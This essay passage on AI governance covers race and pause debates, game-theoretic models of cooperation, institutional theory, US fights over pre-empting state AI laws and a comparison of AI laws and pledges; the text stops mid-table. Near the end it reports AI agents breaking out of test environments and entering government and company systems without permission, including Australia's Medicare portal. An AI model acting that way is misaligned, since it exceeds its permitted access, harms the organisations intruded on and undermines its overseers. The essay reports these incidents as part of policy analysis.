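The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged developers to work together. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

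Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, then went further than the employees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. By November, Amodei had turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These include independent evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

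Governments were less receptive. Leicht and Singer reported in September that President Trump had shown no interest and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering. Singer thought China's position might change if its own companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their models. Some people thought Trump could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

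### Deals between unequal rivals

Karpf's remark about Anthropic applies to countries too, because a slowdown that freezes the ranking benefits whoever is ahead. Suppose the agreement gives the leader 3.5 a round and the follower 2.5, instead of 3 each, while the other payoffs stay the same. The leader will keep the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.25, but the follower needs at least 0.75, because it gains 1.5 once by cheating and then loses only 0.5 a round.

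Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual deal. In the example, a threat that lowers the follower's payoff without a deal from 2 to 1 reduces its required discount factor from 0.75 to 0.5. Giving the follower a better share of the benefits, so that each side gets 3 again under the agreement, would also reduce it to 0.5, without any threat.

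Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact that does not depend on trust. She says restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and she proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think the two countries are not yet ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss.

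### Whether anyone should stop first

If governments do not act, a company that fears AI must decide whether to keep building it. In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an attack on the view that such companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition of SURA as a duty for safety-minded companies to stop, for their worried employees to resign and for concerned countries to restrict AI, whether or not their rivals carry on.

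Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen. He calls the alternatives Plan C and thinks SURA would damage them. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, safety-minded companies would build as large a lead as they can and pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They would then work on safety and release their AI at the last moment before anyone else catches up.

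Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this plan, since its leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, argues similarly that precautions are costly and that only companies with a lead and some market power can pay for them. He also says AI has no realistic way to kill everyone in the next three years, so he sees less to lose by continuing.

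Buterin objects that Plan C works equally well for good and bad causes. Any company or country can believe it is the careful one and race for that reason, and its rivals cannot tell whether it is right. In the two-developer game, each developer would skip the test because it trusted itself more than the other, and each would get a payoff of 2.

Much of the disagreement is about how a careful company's presence in the race affects the risk. Suppose a disaster is worth −20 to everyone, racing without a disaster is worth 2 to the company, and a careless rival will race whatever happens. If the rival races alone, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, so a company that stays out expects −2. If joining raises the chance to 30 per cent, the company expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.6 and should stay out even though its rival continues. If its care lowers the chance to 5 per cent, it expects 0.95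 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 and should join.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the hope for a good result therefore rests on Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks working for one plan harms the other less often than Alexander claims, and he expects moderate versions of SURA to help even Plan C, though he is unsure.

Alexander later replied that SURA is like demanding that one country give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Ben Pace answered with other comparisons, such as a Mexican government facing two militias. One plans to overthrow it, and the other plans to do so first to stop its rival. Pace's comparison puts the reader in a government that could arrest both militias, rather than on one side of a conflict as Alexander's does. It therefore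 fits a legislature better than a company whose rivals no government will restrain.

### Pausing on condition

Alexander had previously complained about opponents who treat a proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral. In his Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one character keeps warning that China would race ahead, even though the other repeatedly explains that China would pause too. Geoffrey Irving made a similar complaint about Alexander in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), arguing that *Against SURA* overlooks pauses that end if nobody follows.

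In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped work on making its models more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and offers to adapt that definition as others join. It moves staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not follow, the company resumes training.

The condition gives the rival, developer B, a reason to follow. If developer A tested forever whatever B did, B could skip testing and get 4 in every round. But if A will soon stop testing alone, B has to choose between 3 a round with an agreement and 2 without one.

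Suppose both developers currently skip testing, and A tries testing alone for one round to see whether B will join. A loses 2 in that round. If B joins, A gains 1 in every later round, which is worth 9 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The trial is worthwhile if B has at least a 22 per cent chance of joining. With a discount factor of 0.8, the chance must be at least 50 per cent. If a one-round lead could settle the race, A's loss from testing alone would be much larger.

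Irving also disputes that a conditional pause is easier for a company to accept than an unconditional one. A conditional pause requires the company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about how others are responding, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. For example, a rival might announce a pause but define it loosely, and the company would have to decide whether that counted.

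### The argument that pausing is impossible

The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* rejects both mutual and unilateral pauses. It describes a capability level past which the leader improves faster than anyone else can follow, so the others eventually give in. It also argues that a country could reach this level in secret, because a dangerous research programme may look like ordinary software work or even safety research until the end, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious within minutes.

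The essay is too strict in claiming that cooperation in a repeated game requires a positive chance that the game will last for ever. A game with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round is certain to end at some point, yet its discount factor can be as high as 0.9, well above the 0.5 that the developers need to cooperate. The essay is more convincing when it points out that the developers' game does not end at random. A player ends it by winning, so the chance to end it is a reason to cheat.

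The essay also applies minimax regret, the rule of choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret. A country that pauses while its rival cheats may lose its independence for good. A country that cheats and is unlucky suffers sanctions or perhaps a military strike. The essay treats this as a limited loss, though it acknowledges in a footnote that a nuclear war might not be. If the loss is limited, cheating has the lower worst-case regret.

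A commenter replied that the cheat may lose too, because the AI itself could win. Suppose the original payoffs hold unless superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable, in which case racing by anyone brings a disaster worth −20 to all. The worst regret from pausing is 2, when the rival races and the AI is controllable. The worst regret from racing is 23, when the rival pauses and the AI is not controllable. A country that minimizes its worst regret should therefore pause. But if permanent subordination to a rival were worth −50 rather than 0, the worst regret from pausing would rise to 52 and the country should race. The rule does not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on whether subordination is worse than the disaster.

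The author agreed that the prize would then be a lottery but did not think this solved the problem of verification. The author also worried that the countries most willing to cheat would be the most reckless.

### Which assumptions evidence could test

| Position | Payoffs | Detection | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A slowdown would probably be good, but a secret cheat could inherit the lead | Hard, and needs new systems | Expects to pause if others verifiably do |
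| Martin and Kelly | Mutual restraint is each state's rational choice | Outsiders can verify and audit constraints | States accept constraints on development |
| Alexander | A careful winner is better than a careless one | Careful companies must know how close their rivals are | Careful companies pause together near the end |
| Irving | Losing some of a lead is an acceptable price | A company can judge, imperfectly, whether others follow | Pauses first, and resumes if others do not follow |
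| *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* | The first to cross a threshold wins for good | Nobody can rule out secret cheating | No promise to pause is reliable |

The disagreement about detection is the easiest to test. One team could try to hide a training run in a real data centre while another tried to find it, and repeated trials would give rough values for p and k. A short pause could also test Irving's assumption about followers, although rivals who refused one year might not refuse after a serious accident.

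Evidence about decisive leads is harder to obtain. Researchers can measure how long followers have taken to match past models, but that record might not reveal a threshold that nobody has crossed. Evidence about the chance of disaster is also limited. Experiments can show whether today's models deceive or resist their developers, but people who accept the same results may still disagree about much more capable systems. The essay predicts that a long pause would leave people arguing about whether it was working.

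How much worse it is to come second than to share the lead depends on what each side values. No experiment can measure this difference, and governments have reason to exaggerate it when they negotiate.

### What rivals can verify

The terms of an agreement must be defined before anyone can check compliance. Leicht and Singer ask whether pacing should mean limiting what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how companies divide their resources between new and existing models. The choice affects how quickly anyone could detect cheating.

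American, Chinese and other researchers distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They consider the three approaches complementary and at different stages of maturity.

Oversight relies on inspectors or evaluators who read records, test models and interview staff, so they can notice things nobody thought to measure, such as a safety team with no influence. How much they learn depends on their access, and a government would hesitate to let a rival's inspectors into its most advanced laboratories.

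In principle, a developer could record a digital fingerprint of each stage of training and later prove mathematically that it trained a model in the declared way, without handing over the model. This would limit the danger of revealing who is ahead, which arises in Armstrong and colleagues' model. However, the proof would not rule out undeclared training runs.

Large AI training runs need many specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and usually a large building, so monitors can trace chip sales, measure power use and watch sites by satellite. Devices on the chips or networks might also show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. These checks reveal little about the purpose of the work, and they become less useful if better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

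The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a banned training run takes one month on all of a country's chips, and monitors can account for 95 per cent of them. The same run on the hidden 5 per cent would take about 20 months. Even when a limit on computing power cannot prevent cheating, it gives monitors more time to find it, though a breakthrough in training efficiency could eliminate that extra time without warning.

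In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) covers both unilateral verification methods, which don't require the other side's consent, and bilateral ones, which do. A government can use satellites and spies on its own, so they suit the period before an agreement, but inspections need an invitation. The two kinds also support each other, since inspectors can use satellite images to decide which sites to ask to visit.

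Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify difficult commitments, while noting that such arrangements took decades to build. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty and inspected each other's sites. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

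## Who chooses the rules and why they last

The 1987 missile treaty lasted until one party preferred to leave. A law inside a country also lasts only while the people who could replace it choose not to. Mechanism designers usually leave those people out and assume a benevolent designer who wants what the social choice rule prescribes and can impose any game form that achieves it. This assumption helps them find out whether any rule could reach a goal, but it does not explain why anyone would adopt that rule. According to Carmona's *On the Notion of Social Institutions* (2002), Hurwicz thought that mechanism design treats institutions as coming from outside the game, or from earlier games among other people.

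Real rule-makers have payoffs of their own. If half the developers have low costs, the regulator's menu of safety tests serves the public better than paying every developer a flat price of 9 for a thorough test. But low-cost developers earn more from the flat price, so a legislator who relies on them for campaign money has a reason to vote for the flat price.

### Losers and the rules that beat them

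People who can predict the results of two rules will usually prefer the rule with the result they like. Riker concluded that disagreements about policy turn into disagreements about rules. For example, majorities of the three directors prefer R to D, D to X and X to R, and each order of votes on the policies produces a different winner. If the board first votes on which order to use, majorities prefer the order that leads to R over the one that leads to D, D's order over X's, and X's order over R's, so the vote on procedure has the same cycle as the vote on policy.

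Riker called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". They remain unchanged long enough for researchers to study them, but people who lose under a rule will try to change it. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, this point is the most important criticism of Shepsle's structure-induced equilibria, which take the rules as given.

Shepsle accepted that people have preferences about rules, but he expected rules to change less than policies. Amending a rule often takes more than a simple majority. The existing rule usually stays in force if no proposal passes, so a new one has to beat it directly. McKelvey's model also attaches no penalty to making a proposal, whereas real challengers risk punishment by the people in control. Suppose a new voting order would be worth 2 to Director 2, who would lose a committee seat worth 4 if the attempt failed.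 The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than two-thirds. If the seat were worth only 1, a chance greater than one-third would be enough.

People who lose under a rule may not know that they will keep losing. Muthoo and Shepsle describe a group that sets its rules before it knows what circumstances it will face. Once the members find out, each can follow the rules, try to revise them or break them. A rule survives as long as no coalition able to replace it wants to do so.

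Reformers can make such a coalition easier to build by letting the losers keep some of what they have. In 1953 Lyndon Johnson, the new Democratic leader in the US Senate, stopped giving senior senators priority for extra seats on the four most powerful committees. Most of the southerners who stood to lose already held several of these seats, and they accepted the change after Johnson assured them that he was not attacking seniority in general.

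### Rules, or ways of playing

Riker and Shepsle both treat a rule as separate from the behaviour it governs. So does the economic historian Douglass North, who in 1990 defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". In this account, the rules come first and people act within them.

Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, contrasts North's view with that of Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert, who think the players supply the rules themselves. Shepsle gives the example of a childhood baseball field beside a creek. A ball in the water normally allowed the runner one extra base, but the child who had brought the bat and ball could insist on counting it as a home run, because the others could not play without that equipment. For Schotter and Calvert, an institution is an equilibrium in which people keep to a pattern because they expect others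 to do so. A written rule that nobody expects others to follow therefore has no force.

The economic historian Avner Greif applied this approach to the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean who hired agents in distant ports. Greif argued that the merchants told each other which agents had cheated and refused to hire those agents again. Each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott, since an agent shunned by everyone else had little future business to lose and was more likely to cheat again. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the traders also used courts, so the boycott may have been only part of what kept agents honest.

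Greif also explained how an equilibrium can slowly change the conditions that support it. If two AI developers tested every model for ten years, they would train many skilled testers and make testing cheaper. But ten years without an accident might persuade the developers' owners that testing was a waste of money.

Carmona considers the two accounts compatible, because the players see a rule where an analyst sees a set of strategies. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala went further in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2015), defining institutions as rules in equilibrium. In their account, a rule puts into words the strategies that people follow in an equilibrium, which helps everyone learn and remember them. Many such rules tie behaviour to a signal that all the players can see. For example, two tribes could fight over pasture, or each could graze its cattle on its own side of a dry riverbed.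 Either tribe can cross the riverbed, but once both treat it as a border, neither gains by crossing alone.

The same can happen between developers whose owners care only about not coming second, for whom "both test" and "both skip" are equilibria. Suppose a standards body with no power to punish publishes a list of high-risk models, and the developers test those models and no others. Neither developer can gain by being the only one to depart from the list, so "test listed models" is both a rule and a description of an equilibrium.

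A reformer who thinks like North would rewrite the law and its penalties. One who thinks like Schotter would try to change what the developers expect of each other, perhaps by having both chief executives appear together in public and commit to testing. With these owners, the second approach may be enough, because each developer tests if it thinks the other is at least 67 per cent likely to test. It would fail with the original payoffs, because skipping is then the dominant strategy and testing is not an equilibrium unless someone changes the payoffs.

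Changing the payoffs requires inspectors, judges and ministers to act, and they are players too. Under the equilibrium account, a reformer therefore has to ask why they would do this work, whereas North's account allows the reformer to assume that they will.

### Promises that rulers cannot make

Some rules survive even though replacing them could benefit everyone. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient result, whoever has the legal rights at the start. If politics worked this way, wasteful rules would soon disappear, because those who gained from a reform could compensate those who lost. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu explained why this often does not happen. Private parties can rely on the state to enforce their contracts, but no higher authority can enforce a contract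 against the people who control the state.

Suppose an economy produces 10 a year, of which a ruler takes 4 and the citizens keep 6. If the citizens invested, it would produce 16, and they could keep 10 and give the ruler 6. Both sides would be better off. There are two ways to arrange this, and both fail:

- The ruler stays in power and promises to take only 6. Once the citizens have invested, the ruler can seize 12 and leave them 4, which is less than they have now. They foresee this and do not invest.
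- The ruler gives up power in return for a pension of 6 a year. After the handover the citizens can stop paying, so the ruler refuses to leave.

Repetition can make the first promise credible. A ruler who keeps it gets 6 every year, while one who breaks it gets 12 once and 4 a year afterwards, because the citizens stop investing. Keeping the promise is at least as good for the ruler if their discount factor is 0.75 or more. A ruler who expects a coup next year has a much lower discount factor, so insecure governments are less able to make credible promises.

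Acemoglu contrasts this with the idea that leaders choose bad policies because they misjudge their effects. Better evidence can correct a mistake, but it won't sway a ruler who already knows that reform would enlarge the economy and fears losing power. Both explanations may apply to the same government, and they are hard to tell apart from outside because leaders who are protecting their position rarely admit it.

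Elected governments have a milder form of the problem, because one legislature usually cannot bind the next. They can make a promise more believable by handing a decision to someone else. Shepsle's example is Britain's Labour government, which soon after being elected made the Bank of England much more independent. Ministers could then no longer cut interest rates before an election, although Parliament could still take the power back.

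### England after 1688

North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England solved the commitment problem after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had demanded forced loans, dismissed judges who displeased them and, in 1672, suspended payments on much of the Crown's debt. After James II lost the throne to William and Mary, Parliament gained lasting control over taxes and a say in spending, and the Crown later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. A king who wanted to default now needed the cooperation of a Parliament in which wealthy creditors had influence.

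North and Weingast's main evidence was that lenders seemed to believe the new promises. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739.

Later evidence was more mixed. In 1996 Gregory Clark studied the returns on land and other private assets over more than two centuries and found no sign that the revolution of 1688 had made private property more secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh reported in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution and moved largely with wars. The growth of the debt is harder to dismiss as evidence, because lenders would not have provided £17 million without some hope of repayment.

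David Stasavage argued that the government's credibility depended on which party controlled Parliament. Lenders were more confident under the Whigs, whose coalition included many government creditors, than under the Tories. If he is right, the same constitution supported strong promises in some years and weak ones in others. This fits the equilibrium account better than the idea that new rules were enough.

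### Why small groups organise first

Some groups hardly take part in bargaining over rules. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group's campaign succeeds, all its members benefit, including those who contributed nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others.

The temptation to let others pay grows with the size of the group. Suppose every dollar spent on lobbying brings a side $10, shared among its members. A firm with half of an industry's sales gets back $5 for each dollar it spends, so it would lobby even if its rivals contributed nothing. If a million users split the $10 equally, each gets back a thousandth of a cent per dollar. The users may therefore stay unorganised, which helps explain regulatory capture.

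Large groups do form, and Olson explained this by the selective benefits they offer, such as insurance or a professional journal, which only members receive. Shepsle adds Richard Wagner's 1966 answer that a political entrepreneur may do the organising because it helps their career. For example, a member of Congress from south Florida, where many retired people live, can win votes by defending pensions even if no pensioner ever joins a lobby.

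### The contest over state AI laws

In 2025 and 2026, Americans fought over who should make the rules for AI. A valid federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. Without such a law, the states' AI laws stand. The form of pre-emption matters a great deal. For example, on a hypothetical strictness scale from 0 to 10, one state sets its standard at 7 and another at 2, and a developer sells the same model in both.

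| Federal action | Strict state | Lenient state | Standard the model must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| A ban on state rules, with no federal rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A federal rule of 4 that replaces state rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A federal floor of 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

A floor protects people in the lenient state but gives the developer no relief from the strict one.

Congress first considered something close to the second row. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language by November.

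President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the steps. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied at each stage that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

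In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

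In July the sponsors drew a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, from the draft. It would set national standards, varying by developer size, for transparency, audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). States could not add duties for developers in those areas, but they could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

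Companies and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among the biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from using the company's donations on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million of his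 own money.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a pre-emption law, and it is still unclear whether the administration can override state laws by itself. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Democrats will then control the House. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump still opposed regulation in September (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)).

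### Where the models fit the contest

Riker's claim that people choose rules for their results fits Leading the Future well. The group wants a national rulebook and wants it to be light, so its interest in uniformity is hard to separate from its interest in leniency. January will provide a test, because if Riker is right, the industry should become less keen on federal law as a stricter one becomes more likely. Trahan's move from a freeze to a floor, two weeks after her party won the House, also fits his claim, although criticism of the June draft may have persuaded her anyway.

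His prediction that rules are unstable has done less well so far. Opponents of the state laws attacked them repeatedly for a year and a half, and Congress left them in place. Shepsle's reply explains this better. State law applies unless Congress replaces it, so its supporters can refuse any federal rule they like less and wait. The executive order looks like an attempt to make waiting less attractive. It also fits Muthoo and Shepsle's observation that American presidents increasingly overreach with executive orders when Congress is deadlocked.

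Pressure can change a state law without a new pre-emption rule, as happened in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based on notices. Federal pressure was not the only cause, because the legislature had already postponed the act in 2025, before the executive order.

There is less evidence on commitment. Under the June draft, the states would have given up their powers at once in return for audits that a later Congress could repeal or a later administration could neglect. If Acemoglu's argument is right, the states' defenders would distrust such a deal. But the safety group objected to the terms and did not question whether Washington would keep them, and others may have felt the same. The three-year limit was a partial safeguard, because the states would have got their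 powers back when it expired. A floor is a stronger safeguard, because the states keep the power to go further.

Olson correctly predicts who organised. A few investors and companies supplied most of the money on both sides, and even the campaign for stronger safeguards relied heavily on a large AI developer. However, his theory does not imply that the organised side will win. Voting takes far less money and effort than lobbying, so a large group can win a vote once it notices an issue. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

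Those losses are weak evidence that voters punished AI money, because it was a good year for Democrats and most of the Republicans either AI network supported lost. The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district avoids that problem. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million there against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

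## Present AI laws and pledges compared part by part

While Congress argued over national AI rules, four arrangements came to cover the developers of the most capable models. Two are laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The other two are pledges, which AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 and in Paris that November.

The AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

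President Trump signed the White House commitment with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and told reporters that it was morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a different group of signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Canadian announcement, summarised in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and invited others to join. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

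| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | White House commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | Six companies, by their own promise | Signatory governments and companies, by their own promise |
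| What they must do, or promise to do | Document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. For systemic-risk models, also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it | Run internal controls, have an internal team and an outside auditor check them, and have a board committee oversee the work | Companies: disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and be able to shut models down. Governments: protect whistleblowers and clarify liability |
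| Who learns what | The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models. The public sees a summary of the training data | The public sees frameworks and reports, with redactions. A state office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A committee of the company's own board receives the auditors' reports | The public sees what companies disclose and the non-sensitive results of evaluations |
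| What a breach costs | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly access to the EU market | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Who can impose that cost | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice | California's attorney general, through the courts | Nobody named | Nobody named |

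### Who sets the standard

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the details. A developer may decline to sign the code, but must then show the Commission in another way that it complies with the Act.

SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. In Ostrom's grammar, the developer writes the aim and the state adds the "or else" (the penalty). A developer can therefore limit its risk of fines by promising little. It can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it may prefer to lower a standard it expects to miss.

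Under the White House commitment, the company sets the standard and nobody outside enforces it. The auditor checks "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, so a company that intended its controls to do very little could pass. Each company can also choose its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before researchers assigned auditors to them at random.

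The signatories of the Paris Call promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This is potentially the most demanding line in either pledge, but it adds nothing in a country whose authorities have set no standards. The promise to support outside evaluation is weaker still. It applies only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could keep it without changing anything it does. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

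### Which models fall outside

Both laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need the most care. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Computation becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. The Commission can add a model below the AI Act's threshold to the list of systemic-risk models, but in California a state department can only recommend a new definition, which takes effect only if the legislature adopts it.

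The arrangements also differ in how they treat models that the public never uses. This matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. Mascellino describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. SB 53 is stronger on internal use. It requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. The White House commitment covers training as well as deployment. In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut down models during training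 and internal use.

### Who hears about a failure

A regulator cannot punish a breach it doesn't know about. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports the White House commitment calls for. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump spoke of naming someone to oversee the agreement, and about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". At the time of the signing, he had not defined this committee's membership, timetable or powers.

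Companies have sometimes been slow to find or report their own failures. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice, and researchers at Transluce discovered the access. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

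A legal duty to report would not necessarily have brought these cases to light sooner, since developers can report only the intrusions they detect. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of its definition of such an incident requires death, injury, or harm caused by a catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to escape its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

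The AI Office has more ways to get information. It can demand documents, and it can access and evaluate a model. A developer that refuses or supplies false information also risks a fine. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three further channels: one for complaints from anyone, one for companies that build products on a model, and one for whistleblowers. These channels partly address a complaint by Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

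The Office's powers are new, and it is uncertain how much it will use them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the right to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). If the critics are right, the Office has too few resources to enforce the rules, like the governments that nationalised forests without hiring enough guards.

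### Fines and revenues

The maximum fines differ enormously. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of about $400 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be $12 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, equal to about 80 seconds of Alphabet's revenue.

We can compare the fines as deterrents by assuming, for illustration, that a breach is worth $100 million to a developer, perhaps because skipping a round of tests lets it release a model a few weeks earlier. The fine alone deters the breach if the chance of being caught and fined is greater than $100 million divided by the fine.

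| Developer's annual revenue | Maximum EU fine | Chance of punishment needed | Maximum SB 53 fine for one violation | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
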